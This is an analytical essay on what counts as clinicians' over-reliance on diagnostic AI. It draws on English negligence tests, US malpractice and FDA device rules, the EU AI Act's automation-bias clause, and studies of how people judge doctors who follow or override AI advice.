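### The Bolam and Bolitho tests

English judges rely on medical experts to tell them what a competent doctor would have done. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces this approach to the 1957 case of Bolam. A patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant or physical restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether those precautions were wise, and the court found no negligence. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible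 body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

In Bolitho (1997), the House of Lords held that this body of opinion must have a logical basis. The experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits, and a judge can reject their view if it doesn't withstand logical analysis.

The Bolitho test matters for uncritical relay because the practice could become common. If most GPs came to pass on "benign" results without looking, Dr Adams could call several of them as expert witnesses and say that he did what responsible doctors do. They would then have to explain why it makes sense to skip a glance that takes seconds when nobody has told the doctor how well the tool performs, and it is hard to see how they could. For Dr Diaz's tool, they could at least point to its validation.

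In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, concluded in a non-binding statement that English courts can deal with harm from AI under existing principles. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce warned that professionals risk being found negligent if they don't understand a tool well enough or don't properly oversee its outputs.

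NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, goes further in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*. It says clinicians should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision, "as with any other test or result". That comparison makes the duty less strict than it sounds, because a GP who gets a normal potassium result considers whether it makes sense for the patient but doesn't measure the potassium again. The guidance also treats AI as a support for clinical judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", so it doesn't rule out autonomous devices.

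No court has yet settled how much checking is enough. NHS Resolution's guidance notes the lack of relevant case law, though cases may be coming. Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor (cited in Sánchez). The General Medical Council, which can restrict a doctor's right to practise, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026). Only two of the 2025 complaints led to an investigation.

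### When following an endorsed tool is reasonable

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, works out how the Bolam and Bolitho tests would apply to diagnostic AI, excluding chatbots and other generative systems. Berz first argues that a clinician may use a tool only if it has regulatory approval and the patient knows about any meaningful part it plays in her diagnosis. If the tool is known to work less well for people like her, the doctor may also have to disclose the extra risk of a wrong diagnosis.

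But approval doesn't show that relying on the tool is good practice. Berz thinks individual doctors can't be expected to judge a complex system's statistics, so courts should look to guidance from bodies such as NICE or the medical Royal Colleges. Courts already treat following NICE guidance as strong evidence that a doctor acted reasonably, and they expect a doctor who departs from it to explain why. By the same reasoning, it is reasonable by default for a doctor to rely on an AI tool that NICE has recommended.

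Berz also asks for two kinds of transparency. Before a clinic adopts a tool, its staff should know what the tool is for, what data it was trained on and where it performs badly. Clinicians should also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool gave a particular result. For example, the screen might show which features of a lesion raised the risk score and whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

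A doctor can lose the protection of an endorsement by using the tool outside its intended scope, on a complicated case it was not trained for, on a group of patients for whom nobody has validated it, or when it is known to give inconsistent answers. She may also be negligent if she doesn't investigate when other evidence, such as the patient's history or a laboratory test, contradicts the output.

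These exceptions largely match Lange's grounds for withholding deference. Berz adds another for cases where a mistake would be grave and the doctor can't see any rationale for the output. In Berz's example, a tool for detecting brain tumours early misses one, the doctor doesn't investigate further, and the delay does irreversible harm. Berz suggests that the missing rationale may itself create a duty to inquire further.

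Read literally, that exception would remove the protection for almost any cancer tool, because every missed cancer is grave and many tools give no reasons. With the illustrative mole tool, the odds were 882 to 1 that a mole marked "benign" was harmless. No sensible court would require 883 biopsies to find one melanoma. Elsewhere, Berz avoids this result by citing Bolton v Stone, a 1951 case about a stray cricket ball, for the principle that people needn't give up a beneficial activity to remove a very small risk. The duty to inquire should therefore depend on how likely and how serious an error would be, and on the burden of inquiring, which is much smaller for a glance at the mole than for a biopsy.

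On Berz's account, Dr Baker is in the safest position. If an examination independently confirms the AI's conclusion, relying on that conclusion is not in itself unreasonable, even if nobody can explain how the system reached it. Dr Adams knows of no endorsement and has no other evidence to cite.

Dr Chen is more exposed to liability than she may realise. She had clinical evidence against the tool's one-word output, and the possible harm was grave. If she wrote her suspicion in the notes, the patient's lawyer would probably begin with that entry. She might look worse in court than a colleague who never examined the mole, though he would have to explain why he hadn't.

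Dr Diaz's protection depends on who endorsed the tool. His clinic's own validation is weaker evidence than a recommendation from NICE, because the clinic chose the tool and saves money by using it. A real clinic that ran DERM alone could cite NHS England's advice, but not if it skipped the second read for a patient with black or brown skin.

Lawyers elsewhere also doubt that a clinician could defend complete reliance on a tool sold as support. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, imagines an Australian patient taking a drug that acts partly as a beta blocker. The software doesn't count it as one and recommends a beta blocker, the clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose. Australian law gives the clinician a defence much like Bolam, but Prictor thinks respected practitioners would be unlikely to testify that absolute reliance on such software is competent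 practice. Checking the medication record would have been easy and would have revealed the mistake. In Romania, a doctor who relies exclusively on an AI diagnosis without checking it may also be liable, according to *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*.

Prictor's reasoning relies partly on the fact that the software's makers designed it to advise an expert, who would then decide. That reasoning doesn't easily apply to a device whose makers instruct the clinic, on the label, to act on the result.

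### Why accuracy alone creates no duty to follow

Berz argues that a doctor has no duty to follow a tool just because it is statistically more accurate than the average doctor. This answers a patient who might argue that her doctor was negligent to override such a tool.

Berz's first reason is that a doctor often can't tell how likely the tool is to be wrong for her patients, since its published scores may come from a different population. The second is that the tool may be better than the average doctor but not better than this one. To show negligence, a patient would have to prove that the tool was better in that case than the treating clinician. The third is fairness, since a rule based on average accuracy could improve care overall while leaving people with rare conditions, or minorities who appear rarely in the training data, with more misdiagnoses than before.

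Berz thinks a clinician could have a duty to follow an AI tool's advice if the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, an authoritative body has endorsed it, and the clinician can make sense of its output. Even then, the clinician could depart from the advice for a good clinical reason, such as evidence that the tool does badly on patients like hers. General unease about AI would not be enough.

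The second reason is convincing only while hospitals lack figures on such disagreements, which they could collect. Suppose a hospital's records showed that a radiologist had overridden the tool 200 times and been wrong 170 times. If she overrode it again without a specific reason and missed a cancer, it would be odd for a court to ignore that record because she couldn't interpret the tool's output. Berz's demand for interpretability also looks too strict, because the experiments on explanations gave little sign that explanations help clinicians spot wrong advice. Berz concedes that such explanations can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

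The Taskforce seems slightly more willing to find fault with doctors who don't use AI. One of its examples, quoted in Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, is a radiologist who fails to use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. Clyde & Co's lawyers expect the Bolam test to decide such a case, so the radiologist would not be found negligent if a responsible and logical body of medical opinion still supported working without the system. Such support will be harder to find as more departments adopt it.

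### What the patient still has to prove

Besides showing that Dr Adams should have looked at the mole, the patient must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that looking would have prevented her injury. In the example used for Goldman's test, Dr Baker would recognise 70% of the melanomas that the tool had passed. If a competent GP would do as well, a court could find it more likely than not that a proper examination would have caught the patient's melanoma. If a competent GP would recognise only 40%, the claim would probably fail, even though Dr Adams had deprived his patient of a real chance of having it caught. She would also need to show that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

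Better tools could make such claims harder to win. A tool that catches all the obvious melanomas will miss mainly the subtle ones, which a GP would probably miss too. Doctors who skip the check would then escape liability more often, because fewer patients could prove that checking would have helped.

A patient harmed by a tool's bad advice may find it harder to get compensation if her doctor was careful. If Dr Diaz was reasonable to rely on the tool and the tool was wrong, he hasn't breached his duty, and his patient's claim against him fails. She could sue the maker, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written with physical products in mind. Clyde & Co's lawyers think it may cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot. The Law Commission plans to review the Act's definition of a product. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation might suit some of these cases better than trying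 to prove negligence. The makers of the retinopathy device have partly addressed the problem by accepting liability for its errors.

When a clinician is negligent, the employer usually pays. An NHS trust is liable for its employees' negligence, and it also owes patients a duty of its own that it can't pass to a supplier. It can try to recover the money from the developer if its contract or the law on sharing liability allows this. These arrangements reduce the financial risk of clinicians becoming liability sinks, but regulators can still investigate them.

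The outcome of many of these cases may depend on records. NHS Resolution advises clinicians to document their reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. For chatbots, Clyde & Co's lawyers suggest also recording the prompt and how the doctor applied the answer to the patient. Berz adds that courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records when it had a duty to. In one case, a court took a more favourable view of a worker's evidence because the employer had never carried out the noise assessments that the law required. A court could treat a hospital that deleted an AI system's logs the same way. Dr Adams has a different problem, because an honest record would have to give the "benign" result on the screen as his reason.

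### Malpractice in the United States

American patients who sue must also prove a duty, a breach and an injury that the breach caused. Traditionally, a doctor had to show the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, which made custom the test. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, note that some states now judge doctors by what a reasonable physician would do. If passing on AI advice became common, a doctor could defend it more easily in a state that goes by custom than in one where the jury may decide that the custom is unreasonable.

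Juries usually settle the question after hearing experts hired by each side. Too few cases have been decided to show how juries treat AI advice, so *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, September 2026) still relied on a hypothetical one.

Some states require clinicians by law to review what AI produces. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. The statute doesn't say that the review must include anything learned from the patient, so a doctor could complete it without seeing the patient. This is less than an independent assessment would require.

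### "Rely primarily" in US device law

Federal law comes closer to defining over-reliance, though its purpose is to decide which software to regulate as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from that regulation. To be exempt, software can't analyse medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must also let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to "rely primarily" on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

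The mole tool cannot qualify for the exemption because it analyses a photograph. The exemption matters more for software that works from text, such as a chatbot that suggests treatments.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version published three weeks earlier. The National Law Review reports that under the January revision, the agency considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, the agency also warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on software, especially when time is short. Considering urgency is sensible, since a doctor with two minutes to treat sepsis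 can't study a list of references.

Developers have found the condition hard to meet. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says that the disclosures the FDA seemed to want in 2022 were "virtually impossible" to provide.

The phrase "rely primarily" is still vague. Dr Chen clearly relied primarily on the tool, since she gave up her own view for it, and Dr Baker clearly didn't. But if a doctor with no firm opinion is persuaded by a chatbot's argument for a diagnosis, the statute doesn't specify how much of her confidence must come from elsewhere. Reviewing the "basis" for a recommendation also falls short of an independent assessment, since a doctor could confirm that a chatbot had cited the right guideline without knowing that her patient was allergic to the drug.

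The condition also concerns the maker's intent, so it doesn't forbid a doctor to relay every answer she gets. It may even do some harm, because a developer can avoid FDA review by designing software for clinicians to check. Patients therefore depend most on the clinician's check when no regulator has examined the software, and the experiments on wrong advice suggest that this check is a weak safeguard.

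### "Over-relying" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, which covers most diagnostic tools. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

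The Act mentions both relying automatically and over-relying without explaining how they differ. Relying automatically sounds like the fault described in the process view. Over-relying should then mean something else, perhaps giving the output too much weight after thinking about it, but the Act doesn't specify how much is too much. The wording also covers only awareness, so Dr Adams could know all about automation bias, and even mention it to his patient, while relaying the result unchecked.

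Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, complain that Article 14 gives no detailed guidance on how to exercise oversight. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate system, turns its doctors into "controllers" who approve the outputs, and gives them more patients because approving is quick. The doctors would soon accept everything, and the clinic would still have a human to hold responsible. Giorgetti and colleagues also read the Act as ruling out full automation for systems that are too risky. That may be right, but a service that audits samples and can switch the tool off is overseeing it, in an ordinary sense of the word, even if nobody confirms each result.

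Article 26 requires deployers, here hospitals and clinics, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The duty to provide support could help the doctors in Giorgetti and colleagues' clinic, because a hospital that leaves them seconds per case is arguably not supporting them. But the Act sets no minimum time or staffing level.

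These duties don't yet bind hospitals that use AI medical devices. The Act came into force in August 2024. Most of its obligations were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the medical device date by up to a year.

### How people assign fault when a doctor follows or rejects AI

Since juries decide many American cases, researchers have asked ordinary people to judge imaginary doctors. Legal scholars had predicted that following unusual AI advice would be legally risky, because courts favour standard care. In March 2020 Tobia and colleagues tested this prediction on a representative sample of US adults. After they excluded people who failed comprehension checks and a few others, 1,356 participants remained.

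Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults the hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The system recommends either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

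Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning that people thought the decision more reasonable:

| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI had advised | 2020 rating | 2023 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
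| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised. In 2023, the increases were 0.42 and 0.29 points, so following the AI's advice raised the rating by about a third as much as before. The two samples came from different survey companies, so this may not mean that public opinion had changed.

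German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore also asked 248 German physicians to rate doctors' decisions, and they were more lenient than the American public. They rated accepting the AI's advice at about 6 out of 7, whether or not the dose was standard. They gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. A group of 1,358 German lay people also rated that doctor lowest, but their ratings depended more than the physicians' did on whether the treatment was standard.

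Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of malpractice claims needn't stop doctors from using AI. But the results also suggest that a doctor who suspects a standard recommendation is wrong for her patient would be safer in court if she followed it, which is an unwelcome incentive. Tobia and colleagues say a high enough risk of harming the patient should outweigh this protection. They also predict that the incentive to accept AI advice will grow as AI use becomes more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what they think is usual.

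Both experiments greatly simplify a trial. Participants heard no opposing experts and didn't deliberate with other jurors. In the later experiment, the researchers told them to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing for a patient to prove. The scenarios varied whether the doctor followed the advice, but not how carefully she considered it. They therefore show little about how a jury would treat Dr Adams if his lawyer defended him for following the system and the patient's lawyer argued that he had done so without checking.

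Research by Choi, Kim and colleagues, published in 2026, comes closer to that question. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two studies of how the public reacts when a hospital injures a patient. In the first, people held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to take legal action if AI was involved than if only a human doctor was. The earlier experiments compared doctors who all had an AI system's advice, and participants judged the doctor's fault instead of the hospital's, so the findings don't contradict each other.

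The second study compared three arrangements: the AI did the main task with limited oversight, the AI produced an output for a doctor to review, or the doctor combined the AI's input with her own independent assessment. People held the hospital significantly less responsible in the third arrangement and were less likely to complain. The public therefore seems to agree in part with the process view, which favours a doctor who forms her own judgement.

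The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration with doctors. That is good advice if the collaboration is real. But participants knew how the doctor had worked only because the researchers told them, and a patient has to rely on the hospital's account. A hospital whose doctors approve every output in a second or two could describe its service the same way, and might receive fewer complaints as a result.

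## Why a precise definition is hard to give

The table shows whether each clinician over-relied under each account. "Either" means the verdict is the same whatever the mole turns out to be.

| What counts as over-reliance | Mole | Dr Adams | Dr Baker | Dr Chen | Dr Diaz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | Harmless | No | No | No | No |
| Accepting wrong advice | Melanoma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
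| Falling short of a rational user | Either | Probably | No verdict | Yes, if deferring is her habit | Probably not |
| Skipping assessment | Either | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deferring outside the conditions | Either | Yes | No | Depends on why she suspects cancer | No |

The rational-user verdict on Dr Chen assumes that missing a melanoma is much worse than doing a needless biopsy. The verdict on Dr Diaz assumes that looking at the mole would not have been worth the effort.

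The accounts agree on only two of the eight cases. Under every account, Dr Adams over-relied when the mole was a melanoma and Dr Baker did not when it was harmless. The accounts differ most over Dr Diaz, who over-relied in both versions, in one or in neither, depending on the account. Learning more about his patient wouldn't settle this, because the accounts lead to different verdicts on the same facts.

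### Accuracy, duty and trust

Over-reliance means relying on a system more than some standard allows, and people use different standards. Suppose a skin-diagnosis tool is right so often that no dermatologist's check would improve its results. If the standard is accuracy, a doctor who passes on every result relies on the tool as much as he should. But *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement. The doctor relies on the tool too much by that standard, however good it becomes.

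Others care most about the patient's trust. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that the relationship between clinician and patient suffers when an "algorithmic authority" takes over human judgement. A doctor who tells his patient that he hasn't looked at the mole might keep the patient's trust while neglecting the duty to judge for himself.

Even with one standard, the same error can fall into different classes. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when someone follows a system without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias when she follows it despite knowing of such evidence. Dr Chen's deference is strong automation bias. Dr Adams shows weak automation bias if looking at the mole would have revealed something suspicious, but no automation bias if the melanoma looked harmless, because then he had no contrary evidence to miss.

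They also suggest that an error can fall outside the concept if the operator had an unreasonable workload. Such a workload is a sensible excuse for an error, but including it in the definition is awkward because a hospital could then reduce automation bias, as defined, by giving its doctors too many patients.

### One act or a standing policy

Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 decisions, the person would make about 40,000 mistakes alone and about one by always following the AI. Always following it is clearly the right policy. Yet if over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, the person over-relied on the AI the one time it was wrong.

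Following a sound policy can also lead a doctor to act badly, as when Dr Diaz passes on the system's "benign" result to a patient who has just told him that her mole bled.

The rational-user account is mostly a way to judge policies. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as a rate across many disagreements, so it could show that Dr Chen defers too often, but not that she was wrong to defer this morning. A regulator deciding whether to license a service needs to judge the policy, while a patient complaining about her own appointment wants to know whether the doctor was wrong to defer in her case.

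### What an observer can see

Two doctors can act the same way and leave identical records even though only one of them checked the AI system's advice. For example, each might read "benign" on the screen, pause, and tell the patient that the mole is harmless. One used the pause to compare the result with the mole, while the other was thinking about something unrelated.

Watching people closely as they check a system's work might not reveal whether they are relying on it too much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked the work of an AI agent, some of which contained hidden defects. Participants could seem fully engaged and still miss a defect, and they were often very confident afterwards. Those who found one tended to take longer and to pause more without typing, but physiological measurements varied too much between people to be a useful general sign. Vigilance also seemed to fade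 fast. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task had come in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that how carefully a person checks can change within a short time.

Over-reliance is hard to prove as well as hard to see. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is hard to prove partly because, for many decisions, nobody can tell what the unbiased outcome would have been.

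In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the missing comparison. They record a user's screen and keystrokes, then use a language model to estimate how an average person would have done the same work without AI. The score is the share of steps that the tool saved, or (m − n) ÷ m, where m is the number of steps without the tool and n is the number with it. They tested the score on 40 software developers, giving half of them one hour for a task and the other half four hours. The average score was 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group, but the developers' own ratings of their mental effort barely differed.

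Suppose that judging a mole unaided takes five steps: asking about its history, looking at it, magnifying it, weighing the findings and telling the patient. Dr Adams and Dr Diaz each take two steps, reading the output and telling the patient, so both score (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.6. Dr Baker and Dr Chen both score about zero because they did all the work themselves, even though Dr Chen then gave up her own conclusion entirely. The score is a useful measure of how much effort the tool saved, but it doesn't show whether a clinician who did all the work then deferred to the tool.

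### Between a glance and a review

If over-reliance means skipping one's own assessment, the definition has to specify how much looking counts as an assessment. A one-second glance at a mole probably doesn't count and a full examination does, but there is no exact point between them at which looking becomes an assessment. Goldman's test is instead whether the clinician is more likely to agree with the tool when it is right than when it is wrong. But she can be slightly or much more likely to, so the test still requires deciding where to draw the line.

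Researchers face the same problem when the answer is a number. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of melanoma at 30%, sees that the tool puts it at 2%, and settles on 23%. She has moved 7 of the 28 points towards the tool, so her "weight of advice" is 0.25. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports results for an estimation task at three cut-offs for counting someone as having relied: 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. This doctor would count as having relied on the tool only at the lowest cut-off. Reporting all three is more honest than choosing one, but readers must still decide whether she relied on the tool.

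Over-reliance is also a matter of degree. Guo and colleagues object that a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a user who followed the AI when her own answer was almost as likely to be right from one who followed it when hers was far more likely to be right.

### When the tool or the patients change

A clinician might catch half of a tool's errors and overturn 1% of its correct outputs. Her review improves the results when the tool is 95% accurate, but makes them worse once an update raises its accuracy to 99%. She then relies on the tool too little, even though she reviews its outputs the same way as before.

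A change in the patients can have the opposite effect. With the illustrative skin tool used for Goldman's test, one in 50 referred moles was a melanoma, and a "benign" result left odds of 882 to 1 that the mole was harmless. Suppose the clinic starts seeing people who have had melanoma before, and one in ten of their moles is a melanoma. The odds before the test are then 9 to 1, and a "benign" result raises them only to 162 to 1. Each patient sent home is more than five times as likely to have a missed cancer, so a clinic that had decided it was safe to relay results without checking them would need to reconsider.

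A definition that includes a number will therefore go out of date. Leaving the number out, as in "relying on a system more than its performance warrants", avoids this problem, but the definition then doesn't say how much reliance is too much.

### Dependence without a single mistake

Suppose Dr Diaz relays results from a well-tested tool for ten years, and each of those decisions is sound. By the end, he can no longer recognise a melanoma. If the tool then fails for a week, his patients have nobody to fall back on, even though he was not at fault on any single day.

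Ibrahim and colleagues call this overdependence, a pattern of substituting a system for one's own judgement and learning, and distinguish it from over-reliance on particular outputs. They think either can occur without the other. They also allow that losing a narrow skill can be harmless. People with calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, but the tool is reliable and mistakes usually do little harm. Judging moles is also a fairly narrow skill, but mistakes can be fatal.

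Other researchers use "over-reliance" for the dependence itself. The *Academic AI overreliance scale*, designed for health sciences students, covers handing one's reasoning over to AI, struggling to study without it, feeling distress when it is unavailable, and harm to university life. A student could score highly without ever accepting a wrong answer from AI. According to the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, some studies also call ordinary reliance "AI dependency", and one definition of dependency is trusting a tool so much that it becomes indispensable, which would also cover most doctors' reliance on blood tests.

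### What published studies count

Raees and Papangelis found three approaches to over-reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' comparison with a first answer. The other two looked at whether the technology's influence on the user was helpful or harmful, which Raees and Papangelis call the "dominance" view.

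The same event can have different names under these approaches. If a person starts with a wrong answer, sees correct advice and adopts it, this is appropriate reliance under the first approach, correct reliance on the AI under the second, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, even though the advice was meant to correct wrong answers.

The figures can differ just as much. Take the earlier example of 1,000 cases, in which the clinician is right 80% of the time and the system 95%. Suppose she sticks to her own answer in half of their disagreements, chosen at random. Researchers could describe her behaviour in any of these ways:

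| What the researchers count | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice she accepted, out of all wrong advice | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Right answers she gave up, out of cases where she was right and the advice was wrong | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Right answers she gave up, out of all disagreements | 20 of 230 | 9% |
| Final answers that match the system's | 885 of 1,000 | 89% |

A reader who saw the 60% and 9% figures in separate papers might think one group of clinicians was far more gullible than the other. On the rational-user account, the clinician under-relies, because she would do best to follow the system every time.

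The 9% comes from the formula for over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. The formula leaves out cases where the person and the AI were both wrong from the start, though their table of the first approach counts these as over-reliance. The formula also makes people look better as systems improve. With a system that was right 99% of the time, the same clinician would score 2% without having become any more careful, because she would have fewer chances to go wrong.

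An experiment's design can also affect what over-reliance means in it. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) gave 462 working adults an AI that always recommended the answer they had not chosen, so its advice was wrong whenever they were right. People followed the AI more often when its messages acknowledged their point of view, whether it was right or wrong. Mizrak and colleagues count a switch to a wrong answer as "harmful overreliance" and a switch to a right one as appropriate reliance. But an adviser that contradicts every answer provides no information, so anyone who was right more than half the time would have done best to ignore it. In that sense the helpful switches were lucky, though participants couldn't have known this. The result is good evidence that a sympathetic manner makes advice more persuasive, but it can't be compared with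 a rate of over-reliance on a tool whose advice doesn't depend on the user's first answer.

Few studies of clinicians measure over-reliance directly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Eighteen recorded what the clinicians did with the AI's advice, usually how often they agreed with it or changed their minds. Only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice, which the review reports as "overreliance" and "automation bias". Several others compared clinicians' accuracy when the advice was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, which is useful evidence but doesn't show how often the advice caused the mistakes.

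Even a single paper can use more than one definition. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance partly as accepting wrong outputs. But when they searched a database of 1,339 AI incidents, they counted cases where people had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. For language models, they also suggest calling it over-reliance when someone relies on the system and doesn't achieve the desired outcome. By that definition, a doctor who follows a correct diagnosis of an incurable cancer has over-relied if the desired outcome is recovery.

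### Whether to define the word, divide it or drop it

One response is to choose a definition for each tool and task. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest picking an outcome that matters, such as whether developers understand their own code, and setting the limit at the point where more reliance makes that outcome unacceptably poor. A skin clinic could similarly decide that relaying a "benign" result without asking whether the mole has changed counts as over-reliance. Staff could follow that rule, an auditor could check it, and the clinic could revise it after each software update.

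Such a rule is probably the most useful response for everyday work. But it doesn't carry over to the next tool, and a clinic might write one that permits whatever it already does. It will also misjudge some people. A few of the developers relied heavily on AI and still understood their code well, because they had used it to learn.

Another response is to keep several concepts and name each one. Fok and Weld distinguish "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the AI was likely to do better than the person. With these terms, along with weak and strong automation bias and overdependence, people could describe Dr Adams and Dr Chen without using one word for two different faults. But few patients or jurors would learn so many terms. A patient who asks whether her doctor relied too much on the computer would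 get several answers and still not know whether she had been wronged.

Researchers could also drop the word. Fok and Weld would accept replacing the term "appropriate reliance" with a measure of how well the person and the AI perform together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Psychologists usually describe performance on such tasks with two rates, which here would be the share of wrong outputs a clinician rejects and the share of right outputs she rejects.

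The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows why both rates matter. By Sánchez's figures, the least experienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 20% of the right ones. Someone who read only that they "over-relied 80% of the time" would tell them to reject more suggestions. The two figures together suggest that they could hardly tell good suggestions from bad, so rejecting more would probably not have helped. (The comparison is rough, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong grade.)

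Reporting both rates seems the best policy for research, provided that experimenters also report how often the system was wrong. But the rates don't settle every question about over-reliance. Dr Adams and Dr Diaz reject none of the system's advice, so both rates are zero for each of them, and the rates don't show whether either misled his patient. A hospital that learns its doctors catch 30% of errors still has to decide whether that is enough, and people disagree about the standard, as discussed above.

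The last response is to accept that "over-reliance" is vague, as lawyers do with "reasonable". Courts manage without a numerical threshold because they can hear experts and compare each new case with earlier ones. A vague word also lets them take account of a busy shift or an unusual patient in ways that a fixed rule wouldn't. But a doctor may find out only afterwards that she relied too heavily on a system, and courts have decided very few cases about AI advice that could guide her.

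Laux and Ruschemeier think that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, and note that the Act explains it only briefly. They suggest that the Act's accompanying technical standards should refer to the latest research on the bias, which would let the term's meaning develop without new legislation. But researchers still measure over-reliance in incompatible ways, so a regulator who looked to their work for a definition would find several different ones.

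Accepting that the term is vague also solves only part of the problem. "Tall" is vague, but people who disagree about whether a man is tall are all thinking of his height. People who disagree about whether Dr Diaz over-relied may be thinking of his patient's chances, his duty to look, or what the patient believed he had done. A court could leave the exact limit of reasonable reliance open, but it would still have to decide which of these it was judging.
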